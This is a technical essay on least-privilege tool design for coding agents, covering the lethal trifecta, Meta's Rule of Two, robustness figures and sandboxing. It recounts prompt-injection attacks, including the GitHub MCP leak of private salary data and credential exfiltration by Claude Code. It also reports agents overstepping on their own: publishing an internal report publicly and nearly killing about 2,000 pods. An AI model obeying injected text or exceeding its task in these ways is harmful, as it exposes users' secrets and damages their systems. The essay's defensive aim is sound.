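# Least-privilege tool design for coding agents with access to source code, credentials, a ticket tracker and the internet

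## What the agent can reach and what least privilege means

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. Well-known examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers give these agents whole jobs, which can include finding the cause of a bug, changing the code, running the tests and sending the change to colleagues for review. To do this work, an agent often has simultaneous access to the source code, credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) for other systems, the ticket tracker where people report faults, and the internet.

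Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. For a coding agent, the rule affects which tools the agent has, what each tool accepts, and how much harm the agent can still do when it goes wrong. Computer scientists formulated the rule for the shared machines of the 1970s, whose programs did roughly the same thing every day, whereas an agent does something different for every request.

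### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out or refuses the actions requested in that text. Anthropic says a harness's functions include accessing files, running shell commands and "permission gating".

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for a named action with stated arguments, such as reading one file. The harness executes each call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final message.

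For example, a developer types "fix ticket 412", in which a customer reports that the monthly sales report leaves out the last day of the month. The first prompt contains nothing about sales reports, so the model requests the ticket. The harness fetches it and adds its text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The model then requests a search for the report code, the contents of two files and a run of the test suite. The tests fail to start because a package is missing, so the model requests an installation, and then a page of documentation on the date library. It edits one line, runs the tests again, pushes the change to a new branch on the company's code host and posts a comment on the ticket. The one-line fix takes about ten tool calls, none of which the developer specified. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence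 for a request to fix failing tests, and tells users they don't need to name the files or the commands.

In this setup, the agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls, so the harness can check each call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding permission at each call, for reads as well as writes, instead of once at the start when the agent receives a broad credential.

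Some tools come from outside the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic explains that the server can run on the user's device or on the internet. The ticket tracker in the example would probably be connected this way. In the protocol version that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July, each request is sent independently, and the announcement's example request has the tool's name in its header. A check on the harness's own tools does not automatically cover tools from MCP servers. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around commands. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

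### Four kinds of access, and how much of each

The agent needs the source code because the cause of a bug can lie in a file that nobody mentioned. It also has to run the code to check that its fix works, and running a test suite executes whatever the project and its packages contain. It seems to need credentials because fetching from or pushing to a private repository requires them. It needs the ticket because only the ticket describes the fault, and it needs the internet to download missing packages and read documentation.

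All four reasons are good, but they justify far less access than an agent has when it runs under the developer's account. The table compares the access justified for ticket 412 with the access a fairly typical developer account gives.

| Access | What the job requires | What the developer's account permits |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reading one repository, editing a few files on a new branch, running the tests | Reading and changing every repository the developer can open, and personal files on the same machine |
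| Credentials | One fetch and one push | Any use of every key and token on the machine, including those for cloud services |
| Ticket tracker | Reading one ticket, posting one comment | Reading, editing and closing tickets across many projects |
| Internet | Downloading a package, reading documentation | Sending any data to any address |

The right-hand column shows the agent's blast radius, which is everything it could read, change, destroy or send out if it goes wrong. The middle column shows roughly what it could still access under least privilege. Even the middle column, as worded, allows more than the job needs, because the job requires a push, and that can happen without the agent seeing the token.

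*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) quantifies the gap between the access an agent has and the access it needs in one common set-up. A developer connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers every repository the developer can access. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in all of those repositories. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

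Excess permissions are normal in computing and long predate agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. An unneeded permission may go unused for years in a fixed workflow, but an agent chooses its actions anew each time and may use it.

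### Least privilege and refusal by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975; design principles reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Every program and user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit they name is limiting the damage from "an accident or error", rather than from an attack. They add that when a privilege is misused, investigators have fewer programs to audit.

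Fail-safe defaults, a companion principle on the same page, covers everything the designer forgot. The designer lists what a program may do and the system refuses everything else, so "the default situation is lack of access". Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something it should have stopped, which normal use may never reveal. For ticket 412, if the designer forgets to permit the package download, the installation fails and the developer complains within minutes. Forgetting to prohibit the command that deploys to production would go unnoticed until an agent runs it.

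Coding agents commonly start with the opposite of least privilege. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that an installed agent inherits the file, credential and network access of the person who runs it. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code does check many commands before running them, either by asking the user or by using a second model to block risky actions. These checks make the agent less likely to use a permission, but it still has that permission if a check fails.

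### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent that runs with a developer's full access has ambient authority, meaning it can use anything the developer can simply by naming it. When an agent working on ticket 412 requests a file, the operating system checks whether the developer may read the file but does not check whether it is related to the ticket.

Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* is the classic account of what goes wrong. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so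 it overwrote the billing information.

The compiler's code was correct. Hardy traced the problem to its authority, which came from two sources, the compiler itself and the user. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a permission for one kind of action on a specific resource. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

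A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that can be led into using them for someone who lacks them. An agent running under a developer's account closely fits this description. Hegelich and colleagues describe it as having two masters, the person who installed it and whichever document or tool description it retrieved last. Surapani and colleagues note that the party choosing an action, the user who set the task, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. In the example, the model chooses the action, the developer set the task, the harness holds the token, and the tracker receives a valid request in the developer's name, with nothing to show that a sentence in a customer's ticket prompted it.

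The agent's case is worse than Tymshare's, because a programmer could rewrite the compiler to keep its two authorities apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Capabilities therefore help an agent less than they helped the compiler. If the agent has legitimate permission to edit the report code, a hostile ticket can still get it to edit that code badly. But without a capability for the payroll repository, the agent can't reach it, even if the ticket fools the model.

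### An attacker, a careless user, a mistake

Outside attackers mainly use prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent reading it follow an outsider's instructions. They place it in untrusted content, meaning any text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. For ticket 412, that includes the ticket, its comments, the documentation page and every file in the downloaded package. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar case, in which a malicious ticket in the tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from the repository and even cloud credentials from elsewhere on the developer's machine. The attack depended on the agent having permission to read far outside its project, and on the developer having switched off confirmation for the tracker's tools or for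 the agent's actions generally.

Removing instructions from everything the agent reads would not be a clean solution even if it were possible. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to take direction from what it finds. Tool documentation, for example, should change its behaviour. An agent summarising one issue may also discover that the issue depends on another and sensibly read both. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it widens the task.

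A user can cause harm without any hostile text. Hegelich and colleagues recount a report that a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent, with administrative credentials, to an unclassified Pentagon network in late 2026. The agent reportedly ran unchecked for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Users can also be deceived. Hegelich and colleagues write that in the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, attackers compromised a developer's machine through a fake recruitment test, then moved through an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers and a token for deploying software.

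An agent can also do damage by mistake, such as by misreading a ticket or deleting a directory that it took for temporary files. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of agents that browse, read files and call tools without fresh approval at each step, includes limiting the damage from a mistaken plan among the reasons for least privilege. Agents are also poor at limiting their own privileges. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of them chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a weaker one would have been enough.

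Withholding permissions helps in the cases of the contractor, the deleted directory and the ticket. Filtering out hostile text would not help with the first two, and training users would not help with the third. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces prompt injection, confused-deputy tool use and developers' own attempts to bypass controls to one cause, which is that agents exercise real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. It gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a failing test, which should not thereby gain write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software.

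### Why the rule is harder to apply to agents

A developer can work out which permissions an ordinary program needs before it runs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. A phone app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to check that the list is accurate. An agent is given its task in ordinary language and chooses its steps based on what it finds, so there is no fixed program to review.

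Their worked example is a request to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the tracker or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, someone or something must revise the policy when the agent's context already holds text from the issue, which an outsider may have written. Wiping the context first would be safe but would discard everything the agent had learned. Parkinson and colleagues find the same difficulty from one task to the next. A read-only token for a single repository would have been right for the summary of open issues, but the user's next request is to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern another repository.

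The developer who typed the task is usually the person best placed to say what it needs, but is seldom a security specialist. Coding agents appeal to developers because they don't have to think about which files and commands are involved, so it is unrealistic to expect them to provide a list of permissions.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent has an advantage over human employees here because its task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a permission set when the task is assigned. This is harder with requests like "fix ticket 412", which carry almost no information. The useful detail is in the ticket, and if a system derived permissions from it, the customer who wrote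 the ticket would help decide what the agent may do.

Even when a developer types only three words, the agent's permissions can be based on what the organisation knows about that kind of job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that fit the current task and change as it develops, with explicit authorisation for any increase. Someone who knows the systems can set the outer limit once for a whole class of jobs, such as bug fixes in one repository. That person has to judge the permissions in combination, because a leak requires several of them together. Developers then work within that limit without having to set it themselves.

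## How the four kinds of access combine into a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, fetch the private data it specifies, and send that data to the attacker, but the theft fails if any one capability is missing.

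Willison counts almost any contact with the outside as external communication. A tool that makes a web request or loads an image can leak data in the URL it requests. A link in the agent's reply can do the same if the user clicks it.

### What each kind of access supplies

Most of the four kinds of access that the agent has for ticket 412 supply more than one of Willison's three parts.

| Access | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel |
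|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Private repositories, personal files on the same machine | Outsiders' contributions, files in downloaded packages | Pushes and pull requests to a public repository |
| Credentials | The keys themselves, and the data they unlock | None directly | Any service where the key permits writing |
| Ticket tracker | Internal tickets, customers' details | Tickets and comments from customers | Comments that customers can read |
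| Internet | Little, unless the agent is logged in somewhere | Web pages, including documentation | Any request to any address |

The tracker can supply all three parts by itself. Suppose the developer's tracker account gives access to every customer's tickets, and the customer who wrote ticket 412 can read the comments on it. That customer can write an instruction in the ticket asking for another customer's details, and the agent can post them as a comment. Cutting off the agent's internet access would not prevent this. Repositories can also supply all three when one account has access to both private repositories and a public one where strangers can file issues.

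Willison partly blames the Model Context Protocol, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. He has collected dozens of attacks, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel that sent data out. But no vendor can do this when users combine tools themselves.

### When a particular item can leak

Willison's condition describes an agent as a whole. To decide on a single permission, a designer needs the condition for a single item of data. An outsider can get an item *d* out of an agent if all of the following hold:

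1. The agent can read *d*.
2. The agent reads something that an outsider can write.
3. The agent has a channel whose audience includes someone not entitled to *d*.

The first part depends on what the agent has permission to read, including data unrelated to its task. If the developer's token covers payroll, for example, the payroll repository counts even when the agent is working on a sales report.

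The third part depends on the item sent as well as the channel. The customer who wrote ticket 412 is entitled to know that the bug is fixed, so telling them in a comment leaks nothing. The same comment box becomes an outward channel if the agent posts another customer's sales figures there.

Designers can easily misjudge who can receive data through a channel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent could read the user's chosen folder and contact Anthropic's own service, which it needs to function. A hostile file in the folder led it to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter had approved the destination, but anyone with an Anthropic account could receive data there. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own token.

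The second part also covers hostile text that arrives through the user. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee gave to Claude Code. Claude sent the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the credentials to be sent. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either keeping the credentials file out of reach, which removes the first part, or blocking the request, which removes the third.

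An accidental leak needs only the first and third parts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own staff. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to finish the job by publishing it on a public code-sharing site, though nobody had planted an instruction to do so. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls, blocked the attempt.

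A leak is therefore possible as soon as the agent can read *d* and has a channel to people who shouldn't see it, even without untrusted content. Untrusted content lets an outsider choose which item leaks and try again if the first attempt fails. Admitting only text from trusted authors stops the outsider, but the agent could still leak *d* by accident. Removing the agent's access to *d*, or the channel, prevents both kinds of leak.

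### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

Three weeks before Willison's essay, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs published a working example in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game, where anyone could file an issue.

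The researchers filed a hostile issue in the public repository. Acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent read the hostile issue, read the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one. The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, contained information about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

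This attack met every part of the leak condition. The token let the agent read the private repositories, a stranger could write the issue, and anyone could read the pull request. Willison's note on *GitHub MCP Exploited* already called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attack needed no bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent reached the private data because the server worked through the user's account. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its owner's permissions on behalf of a stranger.

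The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The permission to remove was read access to the private repositories, because no job on the Pacman game required it. The agent's task was to read the issues, so that access had to stay. The agent didn't need to open pull requests to read issues, and removing that permission would also have stopped the leak, but the owner would probably have wanted it back as soon as an issue needed fixing. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent would still have seen the request for the salary in the hostile issue, but could not have read the salary.

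A commenter on *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already let users create a token for a single repository. Invariant Labs recommend giving agents access only to the repositories they need, but consider fixed tokens too rigid for a developer who moves between projects. They propose a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that limits it to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack at the first request for a private repository.

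In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower response, a check for secrets (credentials) in MCP tool calls involving public repositories. The demonstration's pull request would presumably have passed this check, because a salary and a plan to move abroad aren't credentials.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned Willison's three parts into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

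- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a coding agent that works across a company's internal systems and can access and change some production systems. It has B and C, so it cannot have A. Meta proposes to filter everything the agent reads by author, with people reviewing any text the filter blocks by mistake. That agent could not take on ticket 412, because a customer wrote it. Handling the ticket requires A to read the report, B to open private code and C to push the fix. Under the rule, the designer must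 either require human approval or divide the job so that the agent that reads untrusted text is not the one that acts.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. The agent can start by researching on the open internet with no access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. This works because an attack has to go through untrusted input (A), private data (B) and outside communication (C) in that order, and the switch removes C before the agent gains B.

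The phrase "change state" is Meta's main addition. A hostile ticket that gets an agent to delete a production database does serious harm even though no data leaves the company. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) acknowledges that his three parts cover only data theft and supports the change. The conditions for damage are easier to meet than those for a leak, as the table shows for an item of data *d* and a resource *r*, such as a branch or a database.

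| Harm | What the agent must have |
|---|---|
| An outsider steals *d* | Read access to *d*, untrusted content, a channel to someone not entitled to *d* |
| The agent leaks *d* by mistake | Read access to *d*, a channel to someone not entitled to *d* |
| An outsider gets *r* changed or destroyed | Untrusted content, write access to *r* |
| The agent damages *r* by mistake | Write access to *r* |

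The third row is a problem for a rule that permits any two properties. Willison praised the rule but soon objected, in a comment on *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that Meta's diagram marked A with C as "safe". He argued that untrusted input and the power to change state can together do harm even without private data. An agent that maintains a public software library may hold nothing private, yet a hostile issue could lead it to add harmful code that thousands of other projects then install. Meta could reply that such a library is a "sensitive system" and so counts as B, but the rule would then depend on the designer recognising that something public can be sensitive.

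A larger omission is mistakes. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the threats the rule does not address, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. Its internal coding agent, which has B and C, complies fully but could still wreck a production system by misreading a request. A similar accident nearly happened at Anthropic when Claude, in a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran, and Anthropic mentions no attacker.

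The rule also treats each property as either present or absent. A token for one repository and a token for every repository both count as B, although misuse of the second could do much more damage. The rule applies within a single session, but many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection that reaches an agent's stored memory loads again each time the agent starts. A session that reads nothing from outside can therefore still have A if the agent saved injected text in an earlier session.

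The rule is still useful. A designer can apply it in a minute, and it would have flagged the GitHub demonstration, which had all three properties and a user who had stopped checking. But an agent that satisfies the rule still needs a limit on each permission it keeps.

### Whether resistant models make this unnecessary

When Willison and Meta were writing, determined attackers nearly always got past defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison summarised in a November 2025 post, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence over many attempts, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated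 all 12. Willison concludes that testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks shows almost nothing about how well it works.

Models have improved greatly since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% with one attempt and 5 to 6% with 100 adaptive attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, because Gray Swan and Anthropic have corrected grading errors in that benchmark, according to the profile page *Gray Swan*. However, the improvement is far too large for those corrections to explain.

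The figure for repeated attempts matters more to a company with a public tracker, where anyone can file a hundred issues. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this gives 9.5%, somewhat above the measured 5 to 6%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% but give about 5.4%.

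For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, compared with 33.6% and 63% in the test. The difference is much too big for the attempts to have been independent draws with the same odds. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others, which pulled the average below the formula's prediction. The lower average is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may target one of the weaker scenarios.

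Results also vary with the kind of tool. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the latter rate only to 57.1%. A designer who gives a coding agent a graphical browser can't assume the agent will resist attacks there as well as it does in the terminal. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat.

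Newer models do better still, at least in their developers' reports. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. However, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, which is a concern when hostile text arrives through a deceived user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure of 97.13% robustness for GPT-6 Sol against attacks through external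 content, which means almost 3% of those attacks succeeded.

### What zero successes in 720 runs can show

The most favourable result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attempt would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

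Most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves. With auto mode off and no permission checks, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 runs across the three models. The difference between two successes and zero is too small to show how much auto mode added. Codex's reviewer made a visible difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

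The comparison between companies is less reliable than it appears from the figures. Both products were tested with Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. Anthropic also says OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

Even with no successes in 720 runs, the true success rate could be above zero. If the runs were independent, a rate of 0.4% would still produce this result about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. But the runs were not really independent, because each scenario was used for ten of them. Zero successes across 72 scenarios is compatible with weakness in as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

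Those limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models being tested. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger, an experienced prompt injection researcher, reported a more successful attack. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relays his report that it worked about 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack relied on the agent's permission to download files and run code. Both results can be correct, because the test sampled one set of attacks and Rehberger looked for a different one. OpenAI has reached a similar view of fixed tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained a model to find new attacks.

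Malicious tickets may be particularly hard to stop. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by Singh, Yang and Chen in which 66.5% of malicious issues got past every safeguard in Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. The agent programs' own safeguards stopped none of the issues, so every refusal came from the models. The rate may be high because an agent assigned to an issue is supposed to follow the instructions in it. A harmful change presented as a bug fix looks like the user's task, unlike hidden text on a web page requesting a password, which conflicts with that task.

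Better models therefore reduce the risk but don't replace limits on permissions. Anthropic, whose models have the best of these results, writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and isn't enough on its own. Resistance to hostile text also doesn't prevent accidents, such as the report that Claude nearly published. But some access can't be removed. For ticket 412, the agent has to read the sales report code and what the customer wrote, and post a comment that the customer will see. All three parts of the leak condition remain for that code, so the model's resistance matters most there, along with any check on what the comment may contain.

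## Choosing the tools and limiting their arguments

Ticket 412 requires one comment in the tracker. A general tracker tool might let the agent comment on any ticket, close tickets and export a list of customers. The agent needs the tool, but a designer can remove most of its functions.

### Four places to narrow a tool

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege by limiting which tools the agent can see, which of them it may call at the current step, which arguments each tool accepts, and how much of the result returns to the model. They also limit what a sub-agent receives, which matters when a designer divides a job between agents.

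The harness determines which tools the model sees, because it writes the list of tools into the prompt. An agent that repairs report code does not need a tool that deploys to production, so the harness leaves that tool out. It must also refuse calls to unlisted tools, since a model can still produce the name of a tool it has read about elsewhere.

The list of available tools can change during a job. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a filter that has a record of the facts each tool requires and produces, and of how risky the tool is. The filter looks for the most efficient route to the goal and shows the agent only the next tools on that route. It hides a risky tool until a trusted step has established that the action is authorised. For a coding agent, the tool that merges a change could stay hidden until the code host records a reviewer's approval.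 A ticket comment reading "approved" must not count, because a customer could have written it.

The filter scores each route by its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, counting a reversible change as 1 and an irreversible one as 4, and chooses the route with the lowest score. With λ = 2, it prefers a safe route to one with an irreversible action even if the safe route takes seven more steps. With λ = 0.5, it sometimes chose the dangerous shortcut and then withheld the tool for lack of authorisation, so half the tasks that needed a risky action failed.

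Iyer and Babu tested the filter on email, calendar and file tasks, using a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. When the agent saw all 100 or so tools, 26 of them risky, every attack succeeded. A filter that considered only usefulness let through a quarter of the attacks. The risk-aware filter at λ = 2 let through none, and the agent still finished every task. With seven real models, the attack success rate also fell from 25% to zero. The identical figures probably reflect the set-up more than the models' judgement, because the test forced the model to select a tool wherever the provider supported that. The filter fails if hostile text can forge the authorisation, and it does not prevent harmful arguments to a tool the agent is allowed to use.

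The harness can show the agent a tool but block its use at certain steps. For example, it might list the push tool from the start but block it until the tests have passed on the current code. Some of these checks need a record of earlier calls. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where a rule might permit either action alone but should block the sequence.

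Arguments matter because a harmful call often uses the same tool as a legitimate one. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the standing rent payment to 1,200. The notice also contains a hostile instruction to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes go through the same tool, so a rule based on tool names has to allow both or refuse both. Similarly, an agent working on ticket 412 could use the same editing tool to repair the sales report or to alter the release pipeline. The safest argument is one that the harness sets instead of the model. For example, the harness can fix the ticket number at 412, so that the model writes only the text of the comment.

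Limiting what tools return reduces the data the agent can leak. The ticket tool can return the title, description and comments without the customer's phone number, and the test tool can return the failing test and its error instead of a full log that may contain passwords. But too much filtering may remove the detail that explains the bug.

### Why a shell defeats most of these limits

A shell lets developers run programs by typing commands. As a tool, it takes one argument, a line of text that can start any program on the machine. A typed tool has a named action and arguments of fixed kinds, so the harness can determine what a call will do before running it. The table shows how each might look for ticket 412.

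| Step | With a general shell | With a typed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Any file the account can open | A file path inside one repository |
| Run tests | Any program, with any options | One of a few named test suites |
| Push the fix | Any version-control command | No arguments, because the harness sets the repository and branch |
| Comment | Any request to the tracker | The text only, because the harness sets the ticket |

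A harness can check shell commands against a list of patterns. A list of prohibited commands is weak because it permits any command its writer forgot, a problem Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. A list of permitted commands is better, but it fails if one of the permitted programs can run arbitrary code.

Many ordinary development programs can run arbitrary code. An interpreter, such as Python's, executes whatever instructions are in its input file. A build script runs the commands in the project's configuration, and a test suite runs both the tests and the code under test. The agent's job includes changing these files, so permission to edit the code and run the tests amounts to permission to run any code with the account's full access. The harness approves the same harmless-looking command each time, even though the agent may have changed what that command runs.

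A typed tool for running tests has this problem too, even if it takes no arguments. No rule about the command can solve it, so a sandbox has to restrict the running process itself. But a sandbox can't replace typed tools. Surapani and colleagues point out that while it may stop a command that deletes the whole disk, it can't determine whether the user's task authorises an email.

A sensible design therefore runs the shell, the interpreter and the tests in a sandbox that contains no credentials, and uses typed tools outside the sandbox to act on the tracker and the code host. The separation has to be complete. If code in the sandbox can find the tracker's token and reach the tracker, it can comment on any ticket, even if the typed tool is limited to one.

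Typed tools are less flexible than a shell because someone has to foresee each need. Suppose the agent needs to find out when the sales report started omitting the last day of the month. With a shell, it can search the project's history, run an old version and compare the results in a few commands. With typed tools, it can do this only if someone has built and maintained a history tool. Long tool lists also take up the model's context. In Iyer and Babu's test, describing every tool at each step used about 22 times as much text as the filtered list. A shell in a sandbox restores most of the lost flexibility for work on local files. The designer then needs typed tools mainly for actions that reach outside the sandbox, which on ticket 412 are reading the ticket, fetching and pushing code, and posting the comment.

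Designers can test whether a permission is necessary by removing it. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) test the permissions requested by the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a repository, since an attacker can use such a file to request excessive permissions. Their program removes one requested permission at a time, runs the task in a sandbox without it and checks the result with functional tests. If the tests still pass, the task didn't need that permission.

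However, there may be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, had several minimal permission sets that authorised different operations, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. On ticket 412, the agent could learn about the date library from a web page or from documentation already on the disk. It needs one of these sources, but not both. A designer who tests permissions one at a time should therefore rerun the test after each removal and start with the more dangerous alternative, which here is the web page because it brings in untrusted content.

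### Writing the limits as rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, provide a language for limits on tool calls and a program that checks each call against them. A Progent rule contains an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on its arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message to the model. In Progent's notation, a rule for ticket 412 could be:

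```
allow edit_file
when { path match "^src/reports/[a-z_]+\.py$" },
fallback return "Only the report code may be edited."
```

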